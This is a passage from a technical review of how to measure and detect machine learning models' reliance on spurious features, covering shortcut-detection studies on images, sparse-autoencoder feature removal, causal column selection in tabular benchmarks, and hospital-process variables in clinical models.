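TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, they found no significant difference between normal and shortcut models. Someone who doesn't think to test for the tag will therefore miss it.

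Training-point ranking has a similar limitation. For a test picture with the cue, the most influential training pictures in a shortcut model tended to contain the cue too, which a user could notice. But a common quality check, the fraction of influential pictures that belong to the test picture's class, went up in shortcut models, so a user who relied on it would trust those models more.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The medians were:

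| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the shortcut model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the shortcut model's median rating by one point relative to the normal model's, whether or not participants knew about the cues. Telling the TCAV group about the cues lowered its median ratings of both models by the same amount, so its rejection of the shortcut model may reflect greater general suspicion as much as a better reading of the explanation, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

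### Differences that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether the explained model uses a shortcut.

For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, using new pictures. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models, so 50% means it found no usable difference.

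The score has a basis in information theory. If shortcut and clean models are equally common, the lowest loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{shortcut}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $P_{\text{shortcut}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of loss because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to estimate this quantity well.

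They first tested the score on artificial explanations. Ideal heatmaps, which marked the cue for shortcut models and the object for clean ones, scored 82.3%, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 51.2%. On Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known shortcuts, ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and noise scored 0.965. This strongly supports the concern about structural similarity, because a score that barely separates a perfect explanation from noise can't be interpreted on a fixed scale.

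They then tested real explanations on two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The table gives the scores when the cue was a small square in the corner:

| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
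| Influential examples | 88.7% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 56.2% |

The most surprising results are in the columns for other classes. These columns cover pictures that neither contain the cue nor belong to the class it marks, yet the classifier could distinguish the models. For 3dshapes, it did so perfectly from heatmaps in which Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

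This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues', since information can be present in a form that people can't read. But the reply doesn't provide a practical way to detect unknown shortcuts. Each classifier learned from 70 models that contained the cue it later had to detect, so the cue was unknown only to an imagined user. The result doesn't show whether a classifier trained on corner squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays.

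The environmental share would discard most of this hidden evidence because it reduces a heatmap to one number for a marked region, and a picture without the cue has no region to mark. Newer image tests don't suggest that attribution has become dependable, since the inconsistent results in *Hide and Seek*, mentioned earlier, date from 2026.

### Switching off internal features

A different kind of test removes the suspected shortcut from the model and measures the change in its accuracy. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Because there was only one environment, and gender predicted profession perfectly in it, no statistical test on those data could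 have labelled gender as environmental.

To get units that people could judge, the experiment used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the text, and most features have zero strength on any given text. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, and then adding a constant gives an approximation of the original activations. The remaining error accounted for 1% to 15% of their variance, and nobody can sort that part into relevant and irrelevant.

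Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate each feature's importance as the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero, and keep the most important features.
2. Read texts that strongly activate each of them and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

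The first step left 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, for example if a feature promoted words associated with women. The environmental share by simple count was therefore 82%.

They measured accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where a classifier that ignores gender should agree with the person's gender only about half the time. The last column below shows accuracy on male nurses and female professors, for whom gender and profession point to different answers. It equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points, because each prediction for these people matches either their profession or their gender, but never both.

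| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified three quarters of the people who didn't fit the stereotype. Switching off the irrelevant features fixed most of these errors, and retraining made the classifier match one trained on balanced data. Removing the neurons in the fourth row helped much less, even though they had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose them by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set.

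This is better evidence of spurious reliance than a large share alone, since removing the features changed the predictions in the expected way. The experiment also needed no labelled examples in which gender and profession disagree, except to check the result. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as usable when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but here they judged the features themselves and already knew that the signal was gender. People without that knowledge might still find the signal more easily than Adebayo and colleagues' participants did, because a list of 67 features with example texts would show them gender whether or not they suspected it.

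### Automated removal tests since 2025

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned this experiment into an automatic test called Spurious Correlation Removal. It trains a biased classifier, switches off a fixed number of the features most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much accuracy on the intended task recovers. A score of 1 means the bias is completely gone (*When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, 2026). On a scale where 0 is the original classifier in Marks and colleagues' experiment and 1 is the one trained on balanced data, switching off the 55 features would score 0.86. The automatic version uses labels for the unwanted attribute instead of human judgement, so it tests only the removal of a known shortcut.

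Karvonen and colleagues applied this and seven other tests to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, had the best removal scores. Most other designs did worse with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrow features, so switching off 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. If so, the environmental share has the same problem here as with near-copies in a table, because an analyst who finds only some of the gender features will underestimate the group's share. Matryoshka autoencoders had no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

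Other researchers adopted the removal test. For example, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to the top 20 gender features on four pairs of professions and found that simply pooling several autoencoders did not work well.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then audited the tests in SAEBench, which he had helped to develop, and recommended that researchers stop using this one. When the test switched off 500 features in Gemma-2-2B, the removal score fell as autoencoders trained for longer. Taken literally, this would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Even when the test switched off 10 features, the score fell during training for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. He also compared four similar designs, each trained from three random starting points, and found that the highest-scoring design changed with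 the starting point.

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a generator of realistic activations whose true features are known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on a version with 16,384 true features and compared each one's removal score with how closely its features matched the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 features switched off, −0.15 with 100, and −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 switched off, a perfect autoencoder made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across variants of the artificial data, the correlation with 10 features switched off ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

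A likely reason is that each unwanted cue in the artificial test is a single true feature. With a perfect autoencoder, switching off that one feature is enough to remove the cue. The test removes 10 or 500 features, so the other 9 or 499 are real features, some of which may help to predict the target. Accuracy could fall for the same reason when an analyst removes a whole group of environmental features from a working model, because the group may include useful information even if the model relied heavily on the shortcut.

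The audit only slightly weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, since they also did best on several other tests. It doesn't undermine Marks and colleagues' result, because they measured accuracy on profession and gender directly instead of using the score to rank autoencoders. Anyone who removes features from a model can also measure accuracy directly, using a modest number of labelled examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Such examples are often hard to find, however, and nobody knows which ones to collect for a shortcut that hasn't been noticed.

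## Real tabular data with features sorted by experts

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which input is environmental, but in a real table someone has to decide which columns to distrust. A common proposal is to trust the causes of the target and distrust everything else. Nastl and Hardt tested that proposal on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They compared models trained on different sets of columns and did not compute feature importance, so they report no environmental shares. But they did test the assumption that makes a large environmental share worrying, which is that relying on variables outside the causal set does harm in a new environment.

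### Sorting the columns of 16 datasets

The tasks are yes-or-no predictions about health, employment, education, benefits and voting. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural shifts, and two from other American household surveys. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, using these definitions:

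- A causal column almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- The arguably causal set contains all the causal columns. It adds columns that the target may affect in return and columns that plausibly, but not certainly, affect the target.
- An anti-causal column is almost certainly an effect of the target and not a cause of it.

The diabetes task uses survey answers from about 1.4 million Americans. The models are trained on white respondents and tested on respondents of other races. Four of the 25 columns are causal: education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set adds 13 more, such as body mass index, diet, exercise and income, for a total of 17. Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Six columns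 are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a past stroke and health insurance, which treatment costs encourage people to buy. The last two columns, state and survey year, have no obvious causal link to diabetes.

| Task | Training environments | New environment | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | white respondents | other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
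| Income | other US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | high school diploma or more | no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Hypertension | normal weight or below | overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Poverty | US citizens | non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Sepsis | up to 47 hours in intensive care | longer stays | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

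The environmental share would depend heavily on which of the two causal sets an analyst treated as stable. If all other features counted as environmental, the even-spread baseline for diabetes would be 84% with the causal set as the stable group and 32% with the arguably causal set.

### More columns, better accuracy

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt tuned between 12 and 23 learning methods, from boosted trees to methods designed for new environments. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, as someone without labels from the new environment would have to. The main comparison involved training 42,000 models.

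| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new environment, all columns against causal | all columns at least as good in 16 of 16 tasks, within error bars |
| Accuracy in the new environment, arguably causal against causal | arguably causal at least as good in 16 of 16, within error bars |
| Loss of accuracy between environments, all columns against causal | clearly smaller with all columns in 7 of 16 |
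| Loss of accuracy between environments, all columns against arguably causal | indistinguishable in 15 of 16 |
| Anti-causal columns added to the causal ones | better accuracy in the new environment in 5 of 5 |

The causal columns had a smaller loss than the full set only for hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Causal models did much the same in seven of the 16 tasks. Wherever the full model beat that constant guess in those seven tasks, nearly all of its advantage came from columns outside the causal set. A measure that removes a group and retrains the model would therefore give those columns a share close to 100%. An analyst who had labelled them all environmental would have predicted that the more accurate model would fail.

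Used alone, the anti-causal columns did no better than a constant guess in the training environments of any of the five tasks that had them, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. They still helped when combined with the causal columns. One possible reason is that accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%, so a column may be too weak to change predictions alone but still change them in combination with others. Suppose a person has a 13% risk of diabetes, and each of two independent warning signs triples the odds. One sign raises the risk to 31%, which leaves the prediction at "no diabetes", but both together raise it to 57%, which changes the prediction.

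Nastl and Hardt suggest why the full set does so well. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others, and more columns bring a model closer to it. This holds only if the mix changes through the inputs and not through the outcome. Suppose 60% of people with certain answers have the condition. If a new environment has half as many of these people with the condition and the same number without it, their risk falls to 43%, and the best prediction changes from having the condition to not having it.

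In their simulations, which included hidden confounders, the full set also predicted best in almost every type of shift. The causal columns predicted best only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal columns. This fits the linear example, in which using the billing code helped over a wide range of shifts.

### Removing one column at a time

In an appendix experiment, Nastl and Hardt removed the anti-causal and other non-causal columns one at a time, retrained, and measured accuracy in the new environment. This is the study's closest equivalent to an importance measure, and unlike most such measures, it describes what a column contributes after the shift.

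Accuracy fell without several columns that have no obvious causal role: relationship to the head of the household for food stamps and income, state of residence for hypertension, and hospital for sepsis. The hospital code can help, even though it looks like an environmental variable, because the sepsis task moves from short stays to long ones, probably at the same hospitals, so differences in risk between hospitals can carry over. The same column could mislead a model at a hospital absent from its training data.

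Removing one column at a time can hide a column's importance if another column nearly duplicates it. The researchers therefore also trained models on 500 random subsets of columns for each of 14 tasks. No subset clearly beat the full set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly and the new environment is a set of ten schools. Every subset that did better there lacked the column for the skill the question tests, such as rounding.

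These random subsets are useful evidence against a large hidden problem, but not against a small one. If three columns did serious harm and each column had a 50% chance of being selected, about 62 of the 500 subsets would exclude all three. Those subsets would also lack about half of the useful columns, so only substantial harm would be noticeable.

The exception is a difficult case for causal sorting. Nastl and Hardt labelled the tested skill causal, and it clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. But its distribution differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones, and a model trained without it did better.

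### Causal labels do not mark stability

Machlanski and colleagues replied that such labels cannot test the theory, because many of the columns labelled causal were not stable. They looked at income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where they saw the largest gaps between causal and full models. Nastl and Hardt had plotted each column's concept shift, a measure of how much the column's relation to the target differs between environments. They made these plots only after sorting the columns and running the experiments.

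In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal but had large concept shifts. The same was true of age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the insurance task. Many non-causal columns had little or no shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unrecorded confounders disturb the relations. They also conclude that the full models did well because they could use stable non-causal columns.

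Part of the insurance result probably comes from how the task defines its environments. The models train on people without a disability and are tested on people with one. Presumably, hardly anyone in the training group reports difficulty seeing or thinking, so even if these difficulties do affect public coverage, a model can learn almost nothing about their effect from the training data.

The shift measure is also hard to interpret. For hypertension, it reaches tens of thousands for single columns, although Nastl and Hardt report only 0.04 for the whole dataset. I would not rely much on the exact bar heights, but the mismatch between the labels and the measured shifts is hard to dismiss because it appears in yes-or-no columns as well as in columns with many codes.

 

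A genuine cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Machlanski and colleagues add that a cause may be recorded so noisily that an effect of the target predicts the target better than the cause does.

Statistical tests did not sort the features better than the experts did. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on the six tasks that allowed it. In four tasks, it rejected every subset of columns, so no set of recorded variables passed as stable across the training environments. In the voting task, it found no causes. For unemployment, it returned two columns, the relationship to the head of the household and whether the person worked last week. The experts had placed neither among the causes and had called the second an effect. With samples this large, a test can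 reject a set over differences too small to matter for prediction, which may explain some of the rejections.

Given the reply, the 16 tasks are strong evidence against treating "not a cause" as "environmental" when computing the environmental share. They are much weaker evidence about a share based on measured stability, because nobody has computed one for these models. If the full models relied mostly on stable non-causal columns, such a share could be low, consistent with their good accuracy.

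### Hidden confounders and useful proxies

In *When Shifts Happen* (2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute this to shifts in hidden confounders, an explanation they first gave in the preprint *When Shift Happens*. For instance, state economic policy may influence both household income and who receives food stamps, and a non-causal column can help by standing in for that policy.

The hidden-confounder example used earlier shows how much a proxy can help. Let $X = H + \text{noise}$ and $Y = X + H + \text{noise}$, where $H$ is unrecorded and both noises have variance 1. Now add a column $W = H + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 0.25. It has no effect on $Y$. Train a linear model where $H$ has variance 1, and use it where $H$ has variance 4:

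| Model | Error in training | Error in the new environment | Best possible error there with the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5X$ | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| $1.17X + 0.67W$ | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

If an expert labels $X$ causal and $W$ spurious, adding $W$ raises the environmental share of permutation importance from zero to 17%, but also cuts the error in the new environment by almost half. A stability test on $W$ alone would also classify it as environmental, because the slope of $Y$ on $W$ changes from 1.60 to 1.88.

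Their general theory is less convincing. It starts from a correct identity for the information that a prediction $\hat Y$ gives about the target. With $\phi$ for the features that the model extracts, $E$ for the environment and $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)\big] - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y).$$

The first term is the information the features give about the target within an environment. The bracket contains four kinds of shift, and the last term is information the prediction doesn't use. Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracket is zero when a hidden confounder affects both inputs and target, if the inputs are all causes or all effects. They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment.

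A small example contradicts the claim. There are two equally large environments, the confounder equals the environment, and a binary input matches the confounder 90% of the time. The target copies the input, with only a negligible direct effect from the confounder. A model that outputs the input then gives almost 1 bit of information about the target overall, but only about 0.47 bits within each environment. The difference of about 0.53 bits is half the bracket, so the bracket is about 1.06 rather than zero.

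The estimates in *When Shift Happens* also look unreliable. For seven of eight datasets, the preprint reports a concept shift $I(Y;E \mid \phi)$, computed on the raw inputs, between 1.88 and 2.13. These values are impossible because concept shift cannot exceed 1 bit when the target is binary. The case for proxies does not depend on these estimates.

The comparison of accuracy by set of columns is more useful. It covers datasets from TableShift with the labels of Nastl and Hardt, and averages over five random settings of each method instead of tuned ones. These are the accuracies in the new environments:

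| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal columns to the causal set improves boosted trees by 6.8 points, while adding all the remaining columns improves them by only 0.3 more. Three of the five methods do slightly worse with those remaining columns than without them. Most of the full set's advantage over the causal set therefore seems to come from plausible causes that the strict definition left out. The columns an expert would most readily call spurious make little difference on average.

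The loss between environments follows a similar pattern. Boosted trees lose 11.3 points with the causal columns, 8.1 with the arguably causal ones and 8.2 with all columns.

### Which columns a fitted model selects

In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring reliance by counting the causal columns in fitted models. Their models are short lists of yes-or-no rules, such as "age above 40", and predict 1 only if every rule holds. The ordinary algorithm adds whichever rule best separates the classes. The invariant version rejects a rule if the target still depends on the environment among the samples it would newly classify as 0. It stops adding rules once the target no longer depends on the environment among the samples that pass every rule.

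In a simulation with two causes of the target, one effect of it and some irrelevant variables, the effect predicted the target better than the causes did. The ordinary algorithm and a decision tree used something other than the causes in all 100 runs, while the invariant version used only the causes in about 96 runs. Invariant causal prediction did equally well with up to five irrelevant variables, but succeeded in only 9% of runs with six and in none with seven.

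Godon and colleagues then used six of the real datasets, with the causal labels of Nastl and Hardt, and allowed up to ten rules. They compared the number of causal columns in each model with the number expected from a random pick, which is the even-spread baseline in another form:

| Dataset | Causal columns before encoding | Causal columns after encoding | Expected in ten random picks | Error, ordinary | Error, invariant |
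|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 43% | 57% | 5.7 | 19% | 19% |
| Income | 17% | 28% | 2.8 | 27% | 32% |
| ASSISTments | 60% | 77% | 7.7 | 7% | 11% |
| College completion | 9% | 9% | 0.9 | 8% | 11% |
| Hospital readmission | 11% | 20% | 2.0 | 38% | 46% |
| Use of health care | 9% | 3% | 0.3 | 27% | 34% |

Encoding categories as yes-or-no columns changes the chance baseline by as much as 17 points in these datasets. Using the baseline calculated after encoding, the invariant models selected more causal columns than expected by chance in four of the six datasets, and the ordinary models did so in two. Ordinary training therefore did not generally favor causal columns.

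The invariant models had higher errors in five datasets and the same error in one. However, Godon and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test data both contained samples from both environments. The errors therefore show how much performance the invariant models lose in familiar environments, but not whether they lose less in a new one. Counting rules also gives a rule that determines most predictions the same weight as one that determines only a few.

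*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why restricting a model to causes makes its predictions worse. The Markov boundary of a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of columns that makes all others redundant. So without a shift, the best inputs normally include anti-causal features.

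Six regression methods were run with different inputs on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 samples and 40 to 1,000 columns. Keeping only the columns in the true boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression and 24% for a neural network. The reduction was only 4% for boosted trees and 2% for the lasso, because both already ignore many useless columns. It was 12% for TabPFN and 18% for TabICL, two networks pre-trained on large numbers of synthetic tables.

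For least squares with $p$ columns, $n$ samples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected extra error from estimating the coefficients is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1},$$

if the columns include the whole boundary. With 1,000 samples, 400 columns add 67% of the noise variance and 40 columns add 4%. With a million samples and 25 columns, roughly the situation in the diabetes task, the extra error is 0.0025%. Redundant columns cost almost nothing there, whereas leaving out a member of the boundary costs accuracy however large the sample is.

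That asymmetry also hurt automatic selection. When Wan and colleagues estimated the boundary from data, the selected columns rarely gave better predictions than the full set, except with methods such as ridge regression that do little selection themselves. With 200 columns, the most reliable estimator improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%. The same causal graph generated their training and test data, so their results concern efficient prediction, not robustness to a shift.

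### Dividing the loss of accuracy among features

Ordinary importance divides up a model's predictions or its accuracy in one dataset. With labelled data from both environments, an analyst can divide up the loss of accuracy between them instead. The grouped Shapley importances $I_E$ and $I_S$ for the environmental and stable variables make this simple. Let $B$ be the model's accuracy after shuffling both groups. The loss of accuracy is then exactly

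$$\big(I_E^{\text{train}} - I_E^{\text{new}}\big) + \big(I_S^{\text{train}} - I_S^{\text{new}}\big) + \big(B^{\text{train}} - B^{\text{new}}\big).$$

Take the rule from the two-variable example that predicts 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its accuracy falls from 72.5% to 50%:

| Part of the accuracy | Training | Test | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental variable $X_2$ | 12.5 points | −10 points | 22.5 points |
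| Stable variable $X_1$ | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| Both shuffled | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The environmental share on the training data is 56%, but the second calculation attributes the whole loss to $X_2$. The results differ because the share measures how much the model uses $X_2$ rather than the loss that results from using it.

The last term of the formula matters a great deal in real data. Nastl and Hardt report that a constant guess, which uses no variables, loses 4.7 points of accuracy between the two diabetes environments and 6.4 between the two sepsis environments, because the less common outcome becomes more common. Their trained models lost roughly 4 to 5 points on diabetes and about 6 on sepsis. This left hardly any loss for spurious reliance to explain in these two tasks, so even a perfect measure of reliance could not have tracked the drop in accuracy.

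Another approach divides the loss among changes in the world instead of columns in the table. In the billing-code example, suppose the code stops following the diagnosis, so that $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the unexplained variation $N$ in the target doubles in variance. The model $0.5S + 0.5Z$ has these errors:

| | Variance of $N$ is 1 | Variance of $N$ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
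| $a = 0$ | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The error rises by 2 in total. The code accounts for 1.375 of this and the harder cases for 0.625, averaged over the two possible orders of the changes. A model that uses only $S$ has an environmental share of zero, but its error still doubles from 1 to 2.

This version requires the analyst to know which parts of the data-generating process can change separately, which in practice requires at least a partial causal graph. Both versions need labelled samples from the new environment, so they can explain a failure only after it has happened.

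## Clinical models and hospital-process variables

In medicine, variables already fall into two groups that resemble the split between stable and environmental variables. Patient variables, such as age or a blood result, describe the body. Process variables describe how the hospital works, such as which scanner took an image, which department ordered it, the hour of a blood test, or whether anyone ordered the test. Process variables are obvious candidates for the environmental group because scanners and habits differ between hospitals. But this grouping is based on where a variable comes from, so analysts still have to check whether each variable's relation to the target changes between hospitals.

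### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in a New York health system. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They passed each image through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, compressed the output to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture. They then used the same images to predict five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables.

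All 19 variables could be predicted better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the 19 were also associated with fracture, so each of these was a possible shortcut.

This doesn't show that the fracture model used them. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues matched each of the 207 test X-rays showing a fracture with the most similar X-ray without one, judged by a chosen set of variables. Suppose 60% of fracture patients and 20% of other patients are X-rayed on the emergency department's scanner. A model that detects only the scanner has an AUC of 0.70. If matching raises the share among comparison patients to 60%, that model's AUC falls to 0.50, while a model that detects the fracture itself still scores above 0.50.

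| Variables matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model had learned very little about fractures themselves. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have revealed almost none of this.

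Like shuffling, matching breaks the link between the process variables and the target, but it uses only real X-rays and so avoids extrapolation.

To check whether matching simply makes the task too hard, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, whose AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The comparison is imperfect because fewer variables were available for matching. The Australian model also had twice as many training images, and it cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept a high resolution. The New York model shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and the scanner was the largest source of variation in its features, so its ten numbers could easily have kept information about the scanner and lost a thin fracture line. The study is better evidence that respectable accuracy can hide such reliance than that fracture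 models usually have it.

The fracture study also shows a limit of computing the environmental share from named columns. Process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve on that. If an analyst deleted the scanner column from a model that used both kinds of input, the image would still contain information about the scanner. The environmental share of the columns would fall to zero, but the model would still rely on the scanner.

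Hidden reliance matters even if a model is used only at the hospital where it was trained, because a doctor who combines its score with what they already know about the patient may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both the images and the patient variables.

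### When doctors order a test

Laboratory tests are easier than pixels to divide into stable and environmental variables, because each test has a result, which describes the patient, and a time, which mostly reflects how the hospital works. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well results and times predicted whether a patient was still alive three years later, using 272 types of test and all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year.

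For 233 of the 272 types of test, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these types and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

The timing of a white blood cell test can be strongly associated with survival. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Few people have blood taken in the middle of the night unless they are seriously ill.

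For 210 types of test, Agniel and colleagues had enough patients with two consecutive measurements to compare models built on the results, on the timing, or on both. Timing here meant the hour, the weekday and the interval between the tests. All models also included age, sex and race:

| Best model | Types of test |
|---|---|
| Results and timing together | 127 |
| Results alone | 26 |
| Timing alone | 21 |
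| Neither improved on age, sex and race | 36 |

Timing predicted survival better than the results did in 118 (68%) of the 174 test types where either group helped. That count doesn't show how large the advantage was. The first row of the table is probably more useful because it shows that, for most tests, each group contains information the other lacks.

Much of the information in a test's timing comes from a doctor's judgement. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 am has usually seen or heard something worrying that the record may not otherwise show. The hour is then a useful proxy for an unrecorded variable, like those in Zuo and Wang's examples.

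However, the proxy depends on the hospital's testing routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes how hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. Suppose a hospital tests 100 patients at 4 am because doctors are worried about them, and 15% die within three years. The hospital then starts testing 900 stable patients at that hour as well, of whom 5% die. The death rate among patients tested at 4 am falls to 6%, although nobody's health has changed. A model that learned the old rate will overestimate the risk for most of them.

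Agniel and colleagues built their models at two hospitals and did not test them elsewhere, and they caution that such a model might not be useful at other hospitals. They also note that some blood values follow a daily rhythm, so the hour of a test is not purely a process variable.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) showed that process information alone can predict death in hospital well. They trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including first-day charges but no laboratory results or vital signs. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to that of published models that use the full record. A high AUC therefore can't rule out that a full-record model relies on process variables, though this result doesn't prove that such models do.

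### COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined external testing with attribution to audit models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then made small changes to it because randomness in training can lead to quite different models. They audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

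The models did worse on X-rays from new datasets. A drop like this could have causes other than a shortcut, such as less severe illness among the new patients.

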